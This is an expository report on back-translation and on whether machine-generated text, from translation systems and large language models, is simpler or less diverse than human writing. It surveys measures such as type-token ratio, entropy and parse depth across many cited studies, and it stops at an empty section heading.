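# Is Machine-Generated Text Simpler than Human Text? Evidence from Back-Translation and the Effects of Training on Model Output

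## What back-translation is and what "simpler" can mean

Back-translation is a way of making training data for machine translation. Developers take sentences that people wrote in the language they want to translate into, have a machine translate them into the other language, and train a new system on the resulting pairs. Researchers have found the machine-translated half of these pairs simpler than human text in several respects, though how well "simpler" describes it depends on what one measures. The finding now matters outside translation too, because language models also learn from text that other language models generated.

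In this report, *natural text* means text that people wrote, either as original writing or as a translation. *Synthetic text* means text that a model generated.

### Parallel data and its scarcity

A translation model learns from parallel data, that is, from pairs of sentences that are translations of each other. In the standard design, as Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, describe it, one part of the network (the encoder) turns the source sentence into a numerical representation. Another part (the decoder) then writes the target sentence one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. Training adjusts the network to raise the probability

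P(y₁, …, yₘ | x₁, …, xₙ)

of the target tokens y in the training pair, given the source tokens x. The learning signal comes entirely from y. The model has to make use of x but never has to produce it, and back-translation exploits exactly that asymmetry.

Parallel text builds up where institutions already pay translators. Europarl, a corpus of European Parliament proceedings, has between 400,000 and 2 million sentences for each of 21 languages, and the United Nations corpus has about 10 million sentences in six languages. Commissioning more translations is expensive and slow, as *Analyzing and Improving Cross-lingual Knowledge Transfer for Machine Translation* (2026) notes, and many language pairs have a few thousand sentence pairs or fewer.

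Text in a single language is far easier to find than parallel text. *HPLT 3.0* (Oepen, Arefev and colleagues, 2025) collected about 30 trillion tokens of web text in almost 200 languages, and extracted from the same crawl about 1.1 billion sentence pairs linking 28 languages with English. For Czech, a fairly well-served language, there were 126 billion tokens of text and 58 million distinct sentence pairs. The English side of those pairs contains about 1.1 billion words, so the parallel text is perhaps one or two percent as large as the Czech text.

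Most of the world's languages have much less parallel text. *Omnilingual MT* (Alastruey, Bafna and colleagues, 2026) describes a system from Meta that covers more than 1,600 languages. Many of these have no parallel text except the Bible, and some lack even that. The team found that translation quality changes noticeably at about 40,000 parallel documents, roughly a Bible plus one other source, and again at about a million.

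### The procedure, step by step

Suppose developers want to translate English into German. They have a modest number of English-German pairs and a great deal of German news.

1. They train a reverse model, German to English, on the real pairs. This needs no new data, only a swap of source and target.
2. They feed the reverse model a natural German sentence: *Der Zug, auf den wir warten, kommt heute leider später.* A good translator would write "Unfortunately, the train we are waiting for is coming later today." The model might write "The train we are waiting for comes later today", which loses *leider* ("unfortunately").
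3. They pair the two, with the synthetic English as the source and the original German as the target.
4. They repeat this for some millions of German sentences and add the new pairs to the real ones.
5. They train the forward model, English to German, on the mixture.

The forward model takes the synthetic English as input and learns to produce the natural German. The missing "unfortunately" does some harm, since the model learns from this pair to add *leider* where nothing in the English corresponds to it. But the German it learns to produce was written by a person. In forward translation, the developers would instead start from natural English and have a machine produce the German, so the model would learn to write machine German, including its mistakes.

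Bathla, Singla and Singla (2026), in *Back-Translation Still Matters*, state the contrast as two loss functions, a loss being the quantity that training pushes down. Write m for a natural sentence and m̂ for the model's own translation of it. Then, leaving out the wording of the prompt,

- back-translation minimises −log p(m | m̂), and
- self-distillation, which is forward translation with the model as its own teacher, minimises −log p(m̂ | m).

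Self-distillation and back-translation use the same kind of pair but predict in opposite directions, which can greatly affect the results. Bathla and colleagues trained a small Llama model, with 3 billion parameters, to translate between English and Odia, an Indian language it barely knew. They scored the output from 0 to 100 with ChrF++, which mainly measures how many short character sequences it shares with a human translation. Before this training, the model scored 7.2 when translating into Odia. After three rounds of self-distillation, it scored 0.5, and 99% of its outputs contained no Odia script. Back-translation without any real pairs reached 19.4. With 1,000 real pairs and the better of two ways of generating the synthetic side, back-translation reached 45.4, compared with 40.9 for the same model trained on 10,000 real pairs alone.

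Odia is close to a worst case for forward translation because the model's own Odia was so poor. In *Using Monolingual Data in Neural Machine Translation*, Burlot and Yvon (2019) worked with English-French and English-German systems that were already competent, and forward translation also helped, though only about half as much as back-translation.

### Origin and present use

Back-translation predates neural translation. From 2009, researchers tried it on phrase-based systems, which assembled translations from stored fragments, mainly to adapt them to a new subject area. Sennrich, Haddow and Birch (2015) brought it into neural translation in *Improving Neural Machine Translation Models with Monolingual Data*. They had 4.2 million real sentence pairs and 160 million German sentences, and they back-translated a random 3.6 million of the German sentences, which took about a week on one graphics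 card. On that year's standard news test, their English-to-German system's score rose from 22.8 to 25.7 BLEU.

BLEU scores a translation from 0 to 100 by the share of its word sequences, up to four words long, that also occur in a human reference translation, with a penalty for output that is too short. A gain of almost three points was large for the time. BLEU scores are much safer to compare within a single study than across papers. Post (2018), in *A Call for Clarity in Reporting BLEU Scores*, scored identical system output under several common text-processing schemes and got results up to 1.8 points apart.

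As a control, Sennrich and colleagues also trained a system on German sentences paired with an empty placeholder instead of an English source, and it reached only 23.2. Adding German text alone therefore helped little. Most of the gain seems to have come from giving the model English sentences to translate, even though a machine had written them.

Poncelas, Shterionov and colleagues wrote in *Investigating Backtranslation in Neural Machine Translation* (2018) that back-translation had become the norm for strong systems because large new collections of parallel text rarely appear. It is still used with large language models. Alastruey and colleagues generated back-translated data for more than 2,000 languages, and in one of their tests it raised the ChrF++ score for translation from English into low-resource languages from 17.0 to 20.8.

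The same reverse model can produce quite different synthetic corpora from the same German news, depending on the decoding method. At each step the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the decoding method chooses among them. Beam search keeps a handful of the most probable partial translations (Sennrich and colleagues kept twelve) and returns the best complete one it finds, which favours the most usual wording and so reduces variety. Sampling draws each token at random according to its probability, so unusual wordings appear about as often as the model predicts. Nucleus sampling does the same, but draws only from the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to a chosen total, such as 90%.

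### Three meanings of "simpler"

The claim that synthetic text is simpler can mean that its individual sentences are less *complex*, that the corpus as a whole is less *diverse*, or that the two sides of a parallel corpus correspond more *regularly*. Each property has its own measures.

**Complexity** is how elaborate individual sentences are. The crudest measure is sentence length in words. Parse-tree depth reflects grammatical structure more directly. A parser links each word to the word it depends on, and the depth is the number of links in the longest chain down from the main verb. In "She bakes bread", both other words depend directly on "bakes", so the depth is 1. In "The dog near the cat slept", the longest chain runs from "slept" to "dog" to "cat" to "the", so the depth is 3.

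**Diversity** is how varied a corpus is in its words or structures. One measure, the type-token ratio, divides the number of different words (types) by the total number of words (tokens). The ratio falls as a text grows because writers reuse words. Heaps's law, a common rule of thumb, puts the number of types in a text of n words at K·n^β, with β near 0.5 for English. If K is 30 and β is 0.5, a text of 10,000 words has 3,000 types and a ratio of 0.30, while a text of a million words in the same style has 30,000 types and a ratio of 0.03. Ratios are therefore comparable only between samples of equal size. A vocabulary growth curve partly avoids this problem by plotting the number of types against the number of tokens read so far, so two corpora can be compared at any length they share.

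Two further measures use the frequency of each word as well as its presence. With p(w) for the share of the corpus that word w takes up:

- Shannon entropy is H = −Σ p(w) log₂ p(w), in bits. It is the average surprise at a word drawn at random from the corpus, and it rises with diversity.
- The Simpson index is D = Σ p(w)², the chance that two random draws give the same word. It falls with diversity. Some authors report 1 − D, which reverses the scale.

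The Simpson index squares each word's share of the corpus. Squaring makes small shares tiny, so the index depends mostly on common words and changes little when a corpus loses its rare ones. The same formulas can measure syntactic diversity by counting parse-tree shapes or sequences of word classes instead of words.

One corpus can be more complex than another but less diverse, as two twelve-word examples show. Corpus A is "The dog near the cat slept. The cat near the dog slept." Corpus B is "She bakes bread. She reads novels. Rain fell overnight. Birds sing loudly."

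| Measure | Corpus A | Corpus B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean sentence length | 6 words | 3 words |
| Parse-tree depth | 3 | 1 |
| Types / tokens | 5 / 12 | 11 / 12 |
| Type-token ratio | 0.42 | 0.92 |
| Shannon entropy | 2.25 bits | 3.42 bits |
| Simpson index | 0.22 | 0.10 |

In A, "the" has a share of 1/3 and four other words have 1/6 each, so the entropy is (1/3)(1.585) + 4(1/6)(2.585) = 2.25. In B, "she" has a share of 1/6 and ten other words have 1/12 each, so the entropy is (1/6)(2.585) + 10(1/12)(3.585) = 3.42. Corpus A has longer and deeper sentences but is much less diverse, so which corpus is "simpler" depends on the measure. Higher diversity doesn't always mean better text, because misspellings and random words also raise the type-token ratio.

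**Perplexity** reflects several of these categories at once. A language model assigns each token in a text a probability given the tokens before it. If the average surprise, −log₂ p, is h bits per token, the perplexity is 2^h. A perplexity of 20 means that the model was on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens. Short stock sentences, repetition, and a familiar topic all lower perplexity. Perplexity is also lower when the model that wrote the text is related to the model that scores it, so low perplexity is weak evidence that machine-generated text is simple.

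**Regularity** is how predictable one side of a training pair is from the other, regardless of what either side looks like by itself. Its basic measure is conditional entropy, H(T | S) = −Σ p(s, t) log₂ p(t | s), the uncertainty that remains about the target t once the source s is known. Suppose human translators render the German *Wohnung* as "flat" half the time and as "apartment" the other half. The English word has 1 bit of uncertainty given the German. If a machine always writes "apartment", the uncertainty is zero. Researchers often estimate conditional entropy with a translation model, since the average negative log probability the model assigns to the target sentences is an upper bound on it.

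The same machine might also write "apartment" for the German *Apartment*, a small self-contained flat. The English is still fully predictable from the German, but the forward model can no longer predict the German word from "apartment". A more uniform source can thus make the forward model's task harder at some points and easier at others.

Word order is another way to measure regularity. An alignment program links each word to its translation, and the alignment is monotonic if the links never cross. A version of Kendall's tau measures the share of word pairs whose order flips between the two languages. Between *Ich habe den Brief gelesen* and "I have read the letter", the verb *gelesen* changes places with two words, so 2 of 10 pairs flip and the value is 0.2. Jurafsky and Martin give a Japanese rendering of "He wrote a letter to a friend" whose words translate in order as "friend to letter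 wrote", so all six pairs flip and the value is 1. Burlot and Yvon used this measure on back-translated text alongside sentence length, tree depth and vocabulary growth. It needs separate treatment because it can vary independently of the others. For example, a word-for-word translation of a sixty-word legal clause can be as long and as deeply nested as the original and still be almost perfectly monotonic.

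## Machine translations compared with human text

The most direct way to test whether back-translated text is simpler is to compare it with the human text it replaces. In 2018 Burlot and Yvon did this with Europarl, where every French or German sentence has an English counterpart. They machine-translated nearly two million French sentences and about as many German ones into English, which gave them two English versions of each sentence, one natural and one synthetic.

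The synthetic English differed from the natural English in four ways.

- **Length.** The synthetic sentences were shorter on average. They also kept closer to the length of the French or German: pairs with equal length on both sides became more common, and pairs with a shorter English side became rarer.
- **Word order.** The synthetic English followed the order of the other language more closely. On the Kendall's tau measure, where 0 means that no alignment links cross, the value fell from 0.048 to 0.018 for French and from 0.068 to 0.053 for German.
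- **Syntax.** Parse trees were shallower, slightly so for English from French and more visibly for English from German.
- **Vocabulary.** Common words took up more of the text. Rare words were scarcer, and new words turned up more slowly as the corpus grew.

The synthetic English was less complex, less diverse and more regular. Reordering dropped by about 60% for French but only about 20% for German, probably because German puts many verbs at the end of the clause and even a literal translator has to move them. The vocabulary result needs a small correction because Burlot and Yvon plotted vocabulary against the number of sentences, so some of the slower growth is due to shorter sentences.

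The translation systems were also not trained on Europarl. They were trained on United Nations documents, news commentary and web text, among other sources, so some of the missing words may have been parliamentary vocabulary that the systems hadn't learned.

Burlot and Yvon expected the shorter sentences and similar word order to help a model learn, and the poorer vocabulary to hurt it. Comparing the texts can't show which effect is larger; that requires training a model on each version. When they did this, the natural English produced the better system.

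### The loss of rare words

Vanmassenhove, Shterionov and Way (2019), in *Lost in Translation*, trained systems on about 1.5 million Europarl sentence pairs and then had each system translate the sentences it had learned from. This removed the problem of unfamiliar subject matter and gave each system the best possible chance of finding the right rare word.

The human English text in the French-English data contained 113,132 different words. When translating the French side into English, a Transformer, the network design behind today's language models, used 40,321. A recurrent network, an older neural design, used 28,742, and a phrase-based system used 106,441. When translating into French, the Transformer never used 87,561 of the roughly 131,000 different words in the human text, and only three of the unused words had above-average frequency.

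These figures exaggerate the loss. Neural systems normally assemble rare words from smaller pieces, but Vanmassenhove and colleagues left the pieces out so that they could count whole words. When a word was missing from a neural system's vocabulary, the system wrote a marker for "unknown" instead. Vanmassenhove, Shterionov and Gwilliam (2021), in *Machine Translationese*, ran a similar experiment with word pieces. The type-token ratio of the Transformer's French was 31% below that of the human French, compared with 63% below in the 2019 experiment. About half of the earlier loss therefore seems to have come from the missing word pieces.

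The 2021 study also borrowed a method from language teaching, where examiners judge a learner's vocabulary by how much of an essay consists of very common words. Vanmassenhove and colleagues ranked all words by their frequency in the original training text. They then measured what share of each text came from the 1,000 most frequent words, from the next 1,000, and from everything else. For French, with LSTM standing for a kind of recurrent network, the shares were:

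| French text | Top 1,000 words | Next 1,000 | All other words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human text | 79.80% | 6.59% | 13.61% |
| Phrase-based system | 81.78% | 6.48% | 11.74% |
| LSTM | 82.95% | 6.18% | 10.88% |
| Transformer | 82.01% | 6.24% | 11.75% |

The share of words outside the top 2,000 was thus about a seventh lower in the Transformer's output than in the human text, and about a fifth lower in the LSTM's. The pattern was similar for English translated from French, the direction that matters for back-translation into English. There, these words made up 12.07% of the human text, 10.70% of the Transformer's output and 9.81% of the LSTM's. If anything, the method understates the effect, because the word list comes from the human text. No other list of 1,000 words could cover more of that text, yet those words made up an even larger share of the machine output.

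A third measure, MTLD, shows a much smaller drop. It is the average number of consecutive words before the type-token ratio falls below a set level, here 0.72. The human French scored 119.4 and the Transformer's French 115.7, a difference of 3%. MTLD works on stretches of about a hundred words, so a word that occurs once in a million barely affects it. A paragraph of this machine French is nearly as varied as a human one, but the loss of variety shows in counts over the whole corpus.

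Machine translations use a narrower range of synonyms than human translations. In the 2019 data, human translators rendered the English "picture" in Spanish as *imagen*, *imágenes*, *visión*, *foto*, *fotos* and *fotografías*, among others. *Imagen* was their most common choice, and all the systems used it even more often, while the rarest options disappeared. This loss of variety might be welcome in technical writing.

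The loss of feminine forms is harder to defend. The human French in the 2021 study contained *présidente*, the word for a female president or chair, 1,490 times. The Transformer produced it 617 times and the LSTM 291 times, and neither ever produced the feminine plural. Since the systems were translating the same sentences, they must often have used *président* or something else instead.

A large loss of vocabulary doesn't by itself predict bad training data. In the 2019 study, Vanmassenhove and colleagues also trained English-to-French systems on the synthetic English. The Transformer trained on this text, which had 40,321 different words, scored 36.3 BLEU on unseen sentences, and the one trained on the natural English scored 36.0. The recurrent network did slightly worse with synthetic English, scoring 33.0 against 33.8. BLEU gives little weight to rare words, so it could miss some of the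 harm from the lost vocabulary.

### Human translations are simpler too

Europarl mixes speeches in their original language with human translations of other speeches. Vanmassenhove and colleagues disregarded this distinction because they wanted to know what a system does to whatever data it receives. But whether the human text is original or translated matters a great deal when asking if machine text is simpler than human text.

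Translated text differs systematically from text that people originally wrote in the same language, and linguists call these differences translationese. The differences don't usually mean that the translation is bad. According to the background survey in *A Dataset for Probing Translationese Preferences in English-to-Swedish Translation* (2026), translations tend to be more explicit than their originals, simpler in words and syntax, and more conventional. *A Natural Diet* (Freitag, Vilar and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of the German *Opferzahlen*, for which "number of victims" is a correct translation, though an English journalist would write "death toll".

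How much simpler translations are depends on the genre. In *Syntactic complexity in translated and non-translated texts*, Liu and Afzaal (2021) compared English translated from Chinese with native British English on 13 measures of syntax. The translations were less complex overall, mainly because they had fewer subordinate clauses, but in news the two hardly differed. Earlier research found that fiction translated into Chinese even has longer sentences than native Chinese fiction.

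A machine translation may therefore be simpler than original writing but no simpler than a human translation. Separating the effect of machine translation from that of translation in general requires original writing, human translations and machine translations in the same language. Freitag and colleagues had all three for German, from ten years of news test sets with about 25,000 sentences in total. For all the measures below except the last, a higher number means more varied word choice.

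| Measure | Machine translation | Human translation | Original German |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of words outside the top 2,000 | 25.1% | 25.4% | 27.9% |
| Type-token ratio | 0.103 | 0.118 | 0.155 |
| MTLD | 144 | 148 | 170 |
| Type-token ratio among synonyms | 0.159 | 0.162 | 0.211 |
| Entropy of word forms | 12.6 | 12.9 | 11.1 |

On the first four measures, human translations score lower than original German, and this drop is 70% to 93% of the total drop from original German to machine translation. Machine translation therefore adds only a small further loss. The last row shows how evenly a text uses the different forms of each word, such as singular and plural, and original German scores lowest on this measure. Freitag and colleagues therefore wanted their own system to match original writing on these measures rather than score as high as possible.

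The comparison between the two kinds of translation is more reliable because both start from the same English sentences. The original German comes from different articles, and German reporters write about different things from English ones, so part of the large gap may come from the topics. Any difference in size between the two collections would also affect the type-token ratio.

*Post-editese* (Toral, 2019) examined post-editing, the common practice of having people correct machine output. It compared post-edited, raw machine and ordinary human translations of the same news and subtitles in six combinations of dataset and language pair. In all six, human translations had the highest type-token ratio and raw machine output had the lowest. Compared with human translations, the ratio was 1.2% to 4.8% lower for post-edited translations and 2.9% to 10.9% lower for raw machine output. Post-editors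 restore some variety but still start from the machine's wording.

Toral also tested how far each translation kept the grammar of its source language. Toral trained one language model on sequences of word classes (noun, verb, adjective and so on) from the source language and another on sequences from the target language, then compared how well each model predicted the translation's sequences. Machine output was closest to the source language, and post-edited text nearly always fell between machine output and human translation.

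Two of Toral's three datasets have flaws. In one, the human translators worked from Czech while the machines worked from English, German or Spanish versions of the same news. In the other, volunteers wrote the human translations and professionals did the post-editing. The third dataset, Chinese news that professionals translated into English, has neither problem. Its ratio was 4.8% lower in post-edited text and 7.0% lower in raw machine output than in the human translations.

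A larger direct comparison found a smaller gap. *Automatic Classification of Human Translation and Machine Translation* (Fu and Nederhof, 2021) compared published English translations of news commentary with Google Translate's, using about 30,000 sentences from each of Czech, German and Russian. The machine translations' MTLD was 3% to 5% lower. Their sentences were about half a word longer (26.3 words against 25.8 for Czech), so the shortening that Burlot and Yvon saw isn't a general property of machine translation.

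Fu and Nederhof then trained a classifier to tell the two kinds of English apart, and it was right 78% of the time. When they replaced rare words with more common ones until both texts had almost the same MTLD, it was still right 77% or 78% of the time, so something other than lexical variety must distinguish the two. Word order is one candidate. Fu and Nederhof cite a 2017 comparison by Ahrenberg in which the human translation had twice as many changes of word order as the machine translation, which fits with the monotonic alignments in Burlot and Yvon's data.

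Not every study found a loss of variety. *Thesis proposal* (2024), a doctoral plan on textual diversity, cites an analysis in which the systems at a 2019 news translation competition matched human lexical diversity. It also cites a Slovenian study in which machine translations seemed more varied than human ones, but much of the extra variety came from mistakes and inconsistent translations of the same term.

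### Translations by large language models

Large language models have narrowed the gap in vocabulary. In *Diversity and Homogenisation in Generative AI Translation*, Shterionov, van Helleman and Vanmassenhove (2026) translated 1,000 English sentences each of news, literature and poetry into Dutch. They used GPT-4o, a 70-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek R1, Jamba 1.5 and, for comparison, the older translation model mBART.

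| Text and measure | Human | mBART | Jamba | GPT-4o | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| News, type-token ratio | 0.232 | 0.211 | 0.227 | 0.225 | 0.223 |
| News, MTLD | 103 | 97 | 104 | 101 | 104 |
| Literature, type-token ratio | 0.206 | 0.197 | 0.209 | 0.207 | 0.208 |
| Literature, MTLD | 131 | 117 | 127 | 128 | 132 |
| Poetry, type-token ratio | 0.338 | 0.270 | 0.288 | 0.302 | 0.303 |
| Poetry, MTLD | 183 | 123 | 152 | 159 | 162 |

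In news, mBART's type-token ratio is 9% lower than that of the human text, and the ratios of the three large models are 2% to 4% lower. On MTLD, two of the three large models match the human text or score slightly higher. In literature, the differences are small and go in both directions.

Poetry is the exception. Its human text was original Dutch writing, and the English that the models translated was itself a human translation of it. The gap in poetry is therefore between machine translation and original writing, with a human translation in between, and can't be attributed to the models alone. The human lines were also about a word shorter on average, which slightly raises the human type-token ratio.

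More varied vocabulary didn't mean better translation. In literature, DeepSeek had the highest MTLD but ranked third for quality. GPT-4o had the best quality scores in all three genres.

*Decoding Machine Translationese in English-Chinese News* (Kong and Macken, 2025) also found that large language models use a more varied vocabulary than dedicated neural translation systems. Language models specialised for translation used a less varied vocabulary than general ones. Both the dedicated systems and the language models wrote shorter sentences than Chinese journalists do, and a classifier could distinguish the output of either from original Chinese almost perfectly. *Dialects of Translationese Shape Language Model Learning* (2026) found that variety also depends on the source language. Machine-translated English was relatively varied when it came from Hungarian or Javanese and least varied when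 it came from Kinyarwanda.

For syntax, the ranking of human and machine translation can reverse. *Does LLM translation align with translation universals?* (Jiang, 2025) compared three sets of Chinese texts across 15 genres: original writing, human translations from English, and translations of the same English texts by OpenAI's o3-mini. Jiang averaged two distances over all the words in a sentence, the number of positions between a word and the word it depends on, and the number of dependency links between a word and the main verb. Both averages are 1 for "She bakes bread" and 2.2 for "The dog near the cat slept."

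Both kinds of translation were simpler than original Chinese in every genre, and the human translations were simpler than the machine ones. Jiang attributes this to people actively untangling complicated English sentences, which the model does not do. If that's right, the model's Chinese is more complex because it stayed close to the English, and a reader might well prefer the simpler version. However, most of the human translators were volunteers on a crowdsourcing website, and professionals might have worked differently. In another language pair, *Relative-to-human benchmark Cognitive Divergence and semantic comprehensibility in Chinese–Uyghur LLM translation* reports no significant difference in the first of these averages between language models and expert translators. The average was also practically unrelated to how understandable the sentences were.

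Although the models now match human translators on several measures of simplicity, their output remains recognisable as translation. In *An Investigation of Translationese in the Generations of Multilingual Large Language Models*, Valentini, Wright and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers to separate original from human-translated passages in Europarl, using no machine output. They then had Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.3 translate human-written passages. In English, German, Spanish and Greek, the classifiers labelled between 92% and 100% of these translations as translated text.

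When the data was limited to speeches by confirmed native speakers, the figures fell to 61% and 76% for the two models in German, and to 88% and 90% in Spanish. The classifiers for this version of the data were also less accurate on human text, so the drop doesn't necessarily mean the translations were more natural than they first seemed.

The features that distinguish translations from original text often have little to do with simplicity. The strongest single clue in Valentini and colleagues' German classifier was the common word *auch* ("also"), which is more frequent in original German. Human readers notice other features, such as unnatural phrasing, which annotators in *Lost in Literalism* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) marked in 45% of English-Chinese and 51% of German-English documents translated by GPT-4 and several contemporary or older models. The other studies used newer models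 (GPT-4o, o3-mini, DeepSeek R1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash), but these all date from 2024 or early 2025, and current models may well do better.

Tests of this kind may also understate the loss of variety, because most of them compare one model's output with one human text. Shterionov and colleagues point out that a model has learned from many writers, so it can show more variety in a single text than one person does and still favour the same wordings every time anyone uses it. In their classification tests, the outputs of GPT-4o, DeepSeek and Jamba were harder to tell from one another than from the human text, although the classifiers relied only on word counts and were far from accurate. A corpus from one model, or from several that write alike, could therefore be much less varied than a corpus of the same size by a hundred translators with different habits of wording, even if each machine text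 has an MTLD score similar to that of human text.

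## Text from large language models compared with human text

Human and machine translations of the same sentence differ mainly in wording, because both must convey the content of the source. When a language model writes a news paragraph or an email from scratch, the content differs too, so its output can't be matched line by line with a human text. To make the comparison closer, researchers give the model material that a person also worked from, such as a headline, the first half of an article or a document to summarise. Whether the model's text is simpler depends on the task, the measure and the model.

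### News paragraphs from two generations of models

*More Aligned, Less Diverse?* (Gude, Santos-Ríos and colleagues, 2026) compares opening paragraphs from *New York Times* articles with paragraphs that models wrote for the same headlines. The articles date from October 2023 to January 2024 and from February to May 2025, with about 25,000 human sentences from each period.

Six base models from 2023, trained only to continue text, generated the text for the earlier articles. These were four sizes of LLaMA, plus Falcon and Mistral. Six instruction-tuned models, further trained to follow requests, generated the text for the later articles. These were three sizes of Qwen 2.5, Llama 3.3, a newer Mistral and GPT-4o. Gude and colleagues call them 2025 models, but all six date from 2024.

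The team then ran every sentence through the English Resource Grammar, a large set of rules, handwritten by linguists, that can analyse about 94% of news sentences. The analysis lists the constructions in a sentence, such as a proper name standing alone as a noun phrase. It also gives each word a lexical type, a class of words with the same grammatical behaviour, such as verbs that take a single noun phrase as their object. A word can belong to more than one type, and *Comparing LLM-generated and human-authored news text* (2025) gives "law" as an example. Gude and colleagues applied the Shannon and Simpson indices to the frequencies of constructions and of lexical types, using the version of the Simpson index that rises with diversity.

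The two kinds of count gave different rankings.

- **Constructions.** Human text was the most varied, the 2023 base models came next, and the newer models came last. The *Times* itself hardly changed between the two periods.
- **Lexical types.** The 2023 base models were the most varied, ahead of the journalists. The newer models fell well below the older ones, and Gude and colleagues describe them as less varied than the human text too.

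The index behind the second ranking depends on the grammatical types of words rather than on vocabulary. Replacing "house" with "mansion" leaves it unchanged, because both are ordinary countable nouns. The 2023 models differed from the newer ones mostly in their use of pronouns such as "I", "we" and "you", which turn up in quotations and chatty passages. Some of the base models' variety may therefore come from drifting out of news style. The newer models relied on adjectives, common nouns and plain transitive verbs. They also used a much narrower range of punctuation, and GPT-4o wrote very few quotations.

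Newer models also left out names, dates and quantities, which Gude and colleagues attribute to greater caution about stating falsehoods. This explanation affects how to read the whole comparison, because the journalist knew the story, while the model had only a headline and the first three words of the paragraph. A base model can fill the gap with an invented senator and sum of money, while a more cautious model writes about "officials" and "concerns". The cautious paragraph is less varied, but a reader would hardly prefer one with invented details.

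Parsing also gave some information about the complexity of single sentences. In the table, ranges cover the six models of each generation.

| | Human, 2023 | Models, 2023 | Human, 2025 | Models, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean sentence length (tokens) | 22.3 | 18.2–19.4 | 22.2 | 25.6–29.9 |
| Sentences of 15 tokens or fewer | 33% | 35–39% | 32% | 1–4% |
| Fragments | 13% | 10–13% | 12% | 2% |
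| Sentences the grammar could parse | 93.4% | 96.4–97.7% | 94.8% | 97.9–98.5% |
| Seconds to parse a sentence of 36–40 tokens | 28 | 24–30 | 30 | 17–25 |

The newer models wrote longer sentences than the journalists and almost no short ones, but their sentences were easier to parse. The parser searches for every analysis that the grammar allows, so a sentence with many possible readings takes longer. At equal length, the 2023 models' sentences took about as long to parse as human ones, while GPT-4o's took a little over half as long. The newer text is therefore more complex than human news in sentence length but simpler in parsing effort. Comparisons of parsing times across the two periods are less reliable because the parser had 21 gigabytes of memory for the first and 31 for the second.

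Much of the difference between the older and newer models could come from the prompts. The older models, all base models, continued from the headline and three words. The newer models, all instruction-tuned, received instructions to act as a professional journalist and write one paragraph of two or three sentences, with no title or bullet points. Those instructions alone would remove most fragments. The fall in diversity could therefore come from the tuning, newer training data or the prompts. The comparison also covers only the opening paragraphs of articles in one newspaper, where a good human writer includes many names, places and dates.

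### Dense sentences

A cleaner test of tuning compares a base model with the tuned version of the same model on the same task. Reinhart, Markey and colleagues (2024) did this with two sizes of Llama 3 in *Do LLMs write like humans?*, and also tested GPT-4o and GPT-4o Mini. They used thousands of English texts from six genres, including academic articles, fiction, blogs and film scripts. They gave each model about 500 words of a text and asked it to write 500 more in the same style. They then compared its output with the next 500 words of the human original, counting 66 lexical, grammatical and rhetorical features.

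The tuned models overused constructions that pack information into a sentence. GPT-4o used present participial clauses, which are built on an *-ing* verb, 5.3 times as often as the human authors did. One of its sentences has two: "Bryan, leaning on his agility, dances around the ring, evading Show's heavy blows." It also used nominalisations (nouns made from verbs or adjectives, such as "development") 2.1 times as often, and joined phrases with "and" or "or" 1.9 times as often. But it used passives without a stated agent only about half as often.

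The Llama base models stayed much closer to human rates than their tuned versions did. Since model family, size and task were the same, tuning is the likely cause of the difference. Larger models were no closer to human style than smaller ones.

These sentences are not simple in the sense of being short and shallow. The finding also fits Gude and colleagues' data, where participial phrases such as "killing all on board" were among the constructions most typical of the newer models. Adding a participle or a second noun can lengthen a sentence while keeping its basic structure easy to parse, which would explain how the newer models' sentences were both longer and easier to analyse.

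Later studies of essays and research writing had similar results. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026), essays people wrote with language models had 50% fewer pronouns, 14% more nouns and 33% more adjectives than essays people wrote alone. The writing mainly shifted from first-person argument to an impersonal, formal style. *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?* (2026) found more complex constructions and denser wording in model-written scientific text than in human text. These differences were weak, however. A statistical model using them scored 0.65 at telling the two kinds of text apart, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

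Model text can, however, score as simpler than human text on readability formulas. *Is AI Catching Up to Human Expression?* (2026) compared human and model texts that express particular emotions. On the Gunning Fog index, which estimates the years of schooling a reader needs from sentence length and the share of long words, the human texts averaged 9.8 and DeepSeek's 3.6. On another formula, based partly on a list of familiar words, the human average was 8.5 and several models scored 1.0 or less. A score that low requires short sentences made almost entirely of everyday words. Both this result and the opposite one are believable, because a model that writes long, noun-heavy sentences when it continues an academic article may write very plain ones when it has to express joy or anger.

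### Summaries

Summaries allow a more controlled comparison because the person and the model start from the same document. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2026) makes this comparison with much newer models than the news and style studies used: GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Qwen3.5 and Kimi-K2.5. Its five datasets include very long documents, science news and European Union legal texts in 24 languages.

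Human summaries were more complex and more varied than model summaries on every measure of wording and syntax. The gaps below are the human score minus the model score, given as ranges across the datasets. The scores are normalised, so a gap of 0.24 in tree depth doesn't mean a difference of about a quarter of a level.

| Measure | Human minus model |
|---|---|
| Type-token ratio | +0.08 to +0.28 |
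| Moving-average type-token ratio | +0.06 to +0.21 |
| Parse-tree depth | +0.05 to +0.24 |
| Modifiers per noun phrase | +0.04 to +0.19 |
| Adherence to the order of the source | −0.19 to −0.03 |

The human summaries were also shorter relative to their sources, which inflates their type-token ratio. The moving-average version avoids most of this problem by averaging the ratio over fixed-size windows that slide through the text. The gap is smaller with this measure but remains, so length can't explain all of it.

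The result on noun phrases contradicts Reinhart and colleagues, who found that tuned models overuse nouns and the constructions around them. The two studies used different tasks, and their models were about two years apart. People who summarize a long document in a few sentences can save space by adding modifiers to each noun. The models compressed less, which made this less necessary. It is hard to tell which difference between the studies matters more without running the same models on both tasks.

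The last row of the table shows that the models followed the order of the document's content more closely than people did. Similarly, Burlot and Yvon's synthetic English stayed close to the word order of the text it was translated from.

Readers ranked the human summaries, which were more complex, above the models' summaries 66% to 90% of the time, depending on the model, mostly because the human ones were more informative and more faithful to the source. But they rated GPT-5.4's and Claude's summaries slightly higher for coherence, and Liu and colleagues suspect that shallower sentences and repeated terms helped.

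### Translationese without a translation

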